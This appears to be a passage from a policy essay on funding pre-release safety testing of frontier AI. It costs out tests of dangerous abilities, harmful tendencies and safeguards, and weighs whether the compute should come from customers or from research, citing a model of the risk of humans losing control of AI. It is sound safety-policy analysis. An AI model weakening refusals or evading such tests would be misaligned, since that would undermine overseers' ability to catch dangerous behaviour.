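Matching testing effort to the severity of the hazard is probably the most useful practice to copy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazards, modeled on US categories for nuclear facilities and biosafety levels for laboratories. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, instead varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford testing, but even the largest developer releases some harmless updates that need less of it.

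Developers can also choose their tests and set the pass marks in advance, which takes almost no compute. The EU's code already requires this for risk limits.

Independent checking also transfers to AI, though aviation's version is imperfect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents aviation as rejecting manufacturers' own assurances, but before the 737 MAX crashes the FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. In December 2026 six AI companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

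Fees like the FDA's could pay for checkers the developer doesn't choose. If the fee were 0.65 percent of development cost, as the FDA's is for the median drug, it would raise about $3.3 million from a $500 million training run, enough to repeat roughly a seventh of the $24 million round.

AI developers could also set a minimum amount of use before release, like the minimum numbers of patients and flight hours. For example, a model might have to complete 3,000 varied tasks for employees under monitoring. If it did nothing seriously harmful and the tasks were independent, this would rule out serious failures in more than about 1 in 1,000 tasks.

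Developers already have some duties after release. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Beyond Training* describes a proposal to go further and copy aviation's separation of reporting from legal liability, so that companies have less reason to hide mistakes. But AI developers can't rely on service history as much as aircraft manufacturers do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that models may become dangerous within a few generations, which leaves little time to build a track record.

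### A severity-based budget for two models

Suppose a developer plans to release a small update to a model that couldn't cause a catastrophe, and a much more capable successor that might help someone make a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. As in the earlier budget, the developer tests for five dangers, an attempt at an agent task costs $200, and a short question and answer costs 3 cents. The developer wants to rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 for moderate failures and 1 in 10,000 for severe ones. The numbers of attempts are invented, but they follow the rule of three.

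| Tests | Small update | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | 500 attempts per danger, compared with the old model: $0.5 million | 4,000 attempts per danger, plus 5,000 long attempts at $800 each: $8 million |
| Harmful tendencies | 3,000 attempts: $0.6 million | 30,000 attempts: $6 million |
| Safeguards during agent tasks | 300 attempts per danger, relying partly on earlier results: $0.3 million | 30,000 attempts for each of the two severe dangers and 3,000 for each of the others: $13.8 million |
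| Safeguards against short requests | 300,000 requests: about $0.01 million | 3 million requests for each severe danger: $0.2 million |
| External evaluators | They review the results | They get another quarter of the compute: $7 million |
| Total | $1.4 million | $35 million |

The successor's tests cost 25 times as much but would still equal only 0.6 percent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026. The cost would rise if attempts resembled one another or if a failure forced the company to retrain the model.

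The developer should grade each model by the harm it could do rather than by how much it has changed, because a small update to the successor would still be an update to a dangerous model. The developer could rely on earlier results for the ability tests, but even slight retraining can change a model's behavior or weaken its refusals, so it would have to repeat the other tests, bringing the total to about $26 million. If the $0.5 million comparison showed that a supposedly small update had made a model much better at hacking, the developer would have to move the model into the higher class. Boeing failed to make this kind of reclassification with MCAS.

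## Who should give up the compute

A $35 million round of tests is small compared with Anthropic's total compute, but the chips it needs are already in use. A developer with no idle chips can take some from capability research or from customers, or it can give its testers a few chips for longer and release the model later. Renting more chips doesn't avoid this choice, because a company short of compute could also use the rented chips for research or to serve customers.

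### What each source costs

Anthropic's paying customers use at most 27 percent of its compute. If a reserve of 1 percent of the total came entirely from their share, they would lose at least 3.7 percent of what they use, and would notice tighter usage limits, slower replies or higher prices. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so if the same split held and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $630 million in sales a quarter, many times what the chips cost. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could raise prices or cut free users' limits first.

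If the same reserve came from capability research, which uses the other 73 percent of the compute, that research would lose about 1.4 percent of its share. The company's models would improve more slowly, which would hurt its shareholders and the customers waiting for better models. The public would also wait longer for better models, but would have slightly more time to prepare for dangerous abilities.

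A developer can run the same safety tests on fewer chips if it delays the release. Suppose a round of tests needs 70,000 chip-days. It takes one week with 10,000 chips and four weeks with 2,500. During the extra three weeks, customers keep using the old model and the company loses whatever the new one would have earned. But if employees are already using the new model, the company's own research doesn't slow down, so outsiders bear more of the burden of the delay.

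### Gan's model

In November 2026, Gan published a model that compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The model covers safety research rather than testing, but its method of counting what is lost under each option is useful for both.

The developer in the model starts by using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Gan follows the developer for 18 months, from when AI can automate coding to when AI outperforms top experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. Stronger AI makes this more likely, while safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk.

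The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving that compute slows the pace by 29 percent. If research's share is halved, research that would have taken 18 months takes 4.1 months longer. The delay would be 7.5 months if total compute stayed constant, but the slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

Gan then lets a regulator reduce the services customers receive over the 18 months by up to 11.5 percent. If all the extra compute for safety research comes from customers, safety research's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and customers' share falls to 35.2 percent.

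Taking the compute from customers reduces their services now but keeps new capabilities on schedule. A percentage point of compute taken from capability research instead removes 25 percent more risk, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each dangerous stage. But customers then wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, because the developer can give them the research chips, if those suit the work, once the 18 months are over and it no longer needs capability research.

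The table converts Gan's results into percentages.

| Who gives up one more point | Services customers lose | Risk of catastrophe removed | Risk removed per 1 percent of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 1.39 points | 1.1 points |
| Research, if customers can later use all its chips | 2.11% | 1.74 points | 0.8 points |
| Research, if customers can later use none of its chips | 1.18% | 1.74 points | 1.5 points |

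Customers would eventually have 95 percent of all compute in the second row and 45 percent in the third. The break-even point is 63.5 percent. If customers will have more than that once the research is finished, delaying it hurts them a lot, and taking the compute from them now does less harm. If they will have less, taking it from capability research does less harm.

The probabilities of catastrophe are assumptions. Gan takes the starting figure of 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project and also tries 25 percent, which leaves the break-even point unchanged. The model includes only one developer and represents its rivals as a fixed limit on delays.

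Gan's answer depends more on how much compute research already has. If research has over 64 percent, losing one percentage point matters little to it, and it should give up the compute no matter what customers can use later. If research has under 42 percent, customers should give up the compute. Anthropic's 73 percent suggests that research should, although that figure includes free users and internal use, so the true share could be below 64 percent. OpenAI's estimated share of about half in 2025 falls between the two limits. The answer also depends on how quickly extra compute becomes less valuable to customers, which Gan had to assume.

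Gan's conclusions about timing don't apply to testing. Gan's best plan in which only customers give up compute starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and then cuts back, because early knowledge protects every later model. A developer mostly learns about one model from a test, so running it a year early has little use. Developers can build good tests early, but that requires staff more than chips.

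### How much a reserve would slow research

Gan's square-root rule gives a simple estimate of what a testing reserve would cost. If research has a share x of all compute and gives up r, its new pace as a fraction of the old one is:

((x − r) ÷ x)^ε

The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly the pace depends on compute. Gan's square root means an elasticity of 0.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with elasticities of 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labor. The table starts from a research share of 50 percent.

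| Points of all compute moved to testing | Slowdown at 0.5 | Slowdown at 0.45 | Slowdown at 1 | Extra time for a year's progress, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2% | 4 days |
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4% | 8 days |
| 5 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 10% | 20 days |

The difference between an elasticity of 0.45 and one of 0.5 is too small to matter for a testing reserve. It also wouldn't change Gan's answer about who should give up the compute, which would be different only if the elasticity were below 0.31 or above 0.85.

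An elasticity near 1 is a more serious possibility. In Greenblatt's model, researchers who lose some compute can still think of ideas and write code, so progress falls by less than compute does. But AI agents running on the same chips now do much of that work. If agents did all the labor and a reserve took compute from both them and the experiments, the elasticities for labor and experiments would add up to 1. Each percentage point reserved would then slow research by 2 percent, and in Gan's model it would be cheaper to take the compute from customers.

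Outsiders can't easily tell which elasticity is right. According to Tadepalli, METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, after allowing for the compute Anthropic would have added to keep up with its faster researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

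A single $24 million round of tests would delay Anthropic's research only slightly under any of these assumptions. Giving up the 13 hours of research compute it requires would set the research back by six or seven hours at an elasticity of 0.5, and by the full 13 hours at an elasticity of 1. The $3 billion round, which rules out failures that happen once in a million uses, would set it back by more than five weeks if Anthropic spread the cost over a year.

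### A standing reserve or a right to interrupt

These estimates assume that testers use all the compute that research gives up. But testing comes in bursts before releases, so chips reserved permanently for testing would be idle much of the time. A developer could instead let other teams use the chips and give testers the right to interrupt their work.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and releases one model every 13 weeks. Its testers need 6,500 chips for the two weeks before each release. That is 13,000 chip-weeks, or 1 percent of the quarter's compute. The table assumes that every interrupted chip loses a day of work.

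| Arrangement | Chips testers have before release | Chip-weeks other teams lose | Of which idle or wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing reserve of 6,500 chips | 6,500 | 84,500 | 71,500 |
| Standing reserve of 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 13,000 | 11,000 |
| Right to interrupt 6,500 chips | 6,500 | 13,900 | 900 |
| 500 standing chips, plus a right to interrupt 6,000 | 6,500 | 19,400 | 900 |

The large standing reserve takes 6.5 percent of all compute, though testing needs only 1 percent on average. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would slow research by almost 7 percent, while the right to interrupt would slow it by about 1 percent over the quarter. The small standing reserve matches the testers' average needs but gives them less than a sixth of the chips they need before the release. The last arrangement uses its 500 standing chips continuously to test partly trained versions, which is probably the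 best use of a permanent reserve.

Interrupting the wrong job can waste a lot of compute. A large training run may use tens of thousands of chips that have to work in step, so removing some can stop the rest. If testers took 6,500 chips from a run that uses 50,000, and the whole run had to wait two weeks, the company would lose 100,000 chip-weeks, more than it would lose by keeping the large standing reserve. The right to interrupt should therefore apply first to jobs that can stop without halting others, such as small experiments, or work for customers who have agreed to wait.

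A right to interrupt other jobs is also easier to ignore. OpenAI promised its alignment team 20 percent of compute, but the team still had to ask for chips every quarter. A developer could list in advance which jobs stop first, require that testers get the chips within a day, and log every refusal. An auditor could test the arrangement with an unannounced drill, even in a quiet week, since testers who can't get 6,500 chips then won't get them just before a launch.

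### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and related projects. Testers run short of people as well as chips, so giving them staff may be as valuable as giving them compute.

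The delay will probably slow Anthropic by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its other research continues, and Epoch AI has found that final training runs account for only a small fraction of research spending on compute.

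By these estimates, permanently reserving 1 percent of compute for testing would set a developer back about four days a year, roughly as much progress as Anthropic has already chosen to give up. The two figures come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it still makes it hard to argue that a company willing to accept the delay can't spare the compute.

The announcement also included the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses new models for capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wait hopelessly inadequate for slowing the race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould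 and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result, a 37-day delay to superintelligence. Even a 60-day wait would slow progress less than it might seem to, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

For testers, 14 days is more useful. That is long enough for the earlier 12-day schedule, with its two batches of five-day attempts, but not for the 20 business days in the EU's code. The wait gives testers time but no chips, because the research teams can keep using all of theirs with the old model.

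### Competitive pressure and joint rules

A developer that gives up compute alone risks falling behind. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. In the announcement of Anthropic's delay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

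This objection is stronger the more compute the developer gives up. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent testing reserve delays research by about four days a year, or 4 percent of a three-month lead. Raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent, with all of the increase taken from a 50 percent research share, would slow research by 23 percent. A year's progress would then take three and a half months longer, enough to lose the whole lead. Competition is therefore a good reason for a company not to adopt the largest proposed shares alone, but it is not a good reason to skip testing.

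Executives might still cut a small reserve if a rival's launch puts them under pressure to release quickly. GovAI's researchers have raised concerns about safety policies that let a company weaken its protections in response to competitors' releases. A reserve with such an exception would fail in the weeks when testers need it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The same could happen with a testing reserve if a company made it public. But Amodei accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects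 that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as on safety.

Binding rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of giving up compute for testing. Amodei wants the law to require outside testing, as well as risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland supports both. If every US developer had to give up 1 percent of its compute, none would lose much ground to the others. They would all lose a few days to Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. The US could therefore require testing without waiting for a treaty. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

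Joint rules would still affect developers differently. If the law required every developer to run four $24 million rounds of testing a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.4 percent of its compute on them, while a developer with $1 billion of compute a year would spend almost 10 percent. If the law instead required 1 percent of each developer's compute, the smaller developer would have only $10 million for testing, less than half the cost of one round. Basing the required tests on how dangerous a model is would help, because a developer with much less compute will usually have a less capable model that needs fewer tests. If a small developer does build a model as dangerous as those of the leading developers, it should have to run the same tests, even if they take a tenth of its compute.
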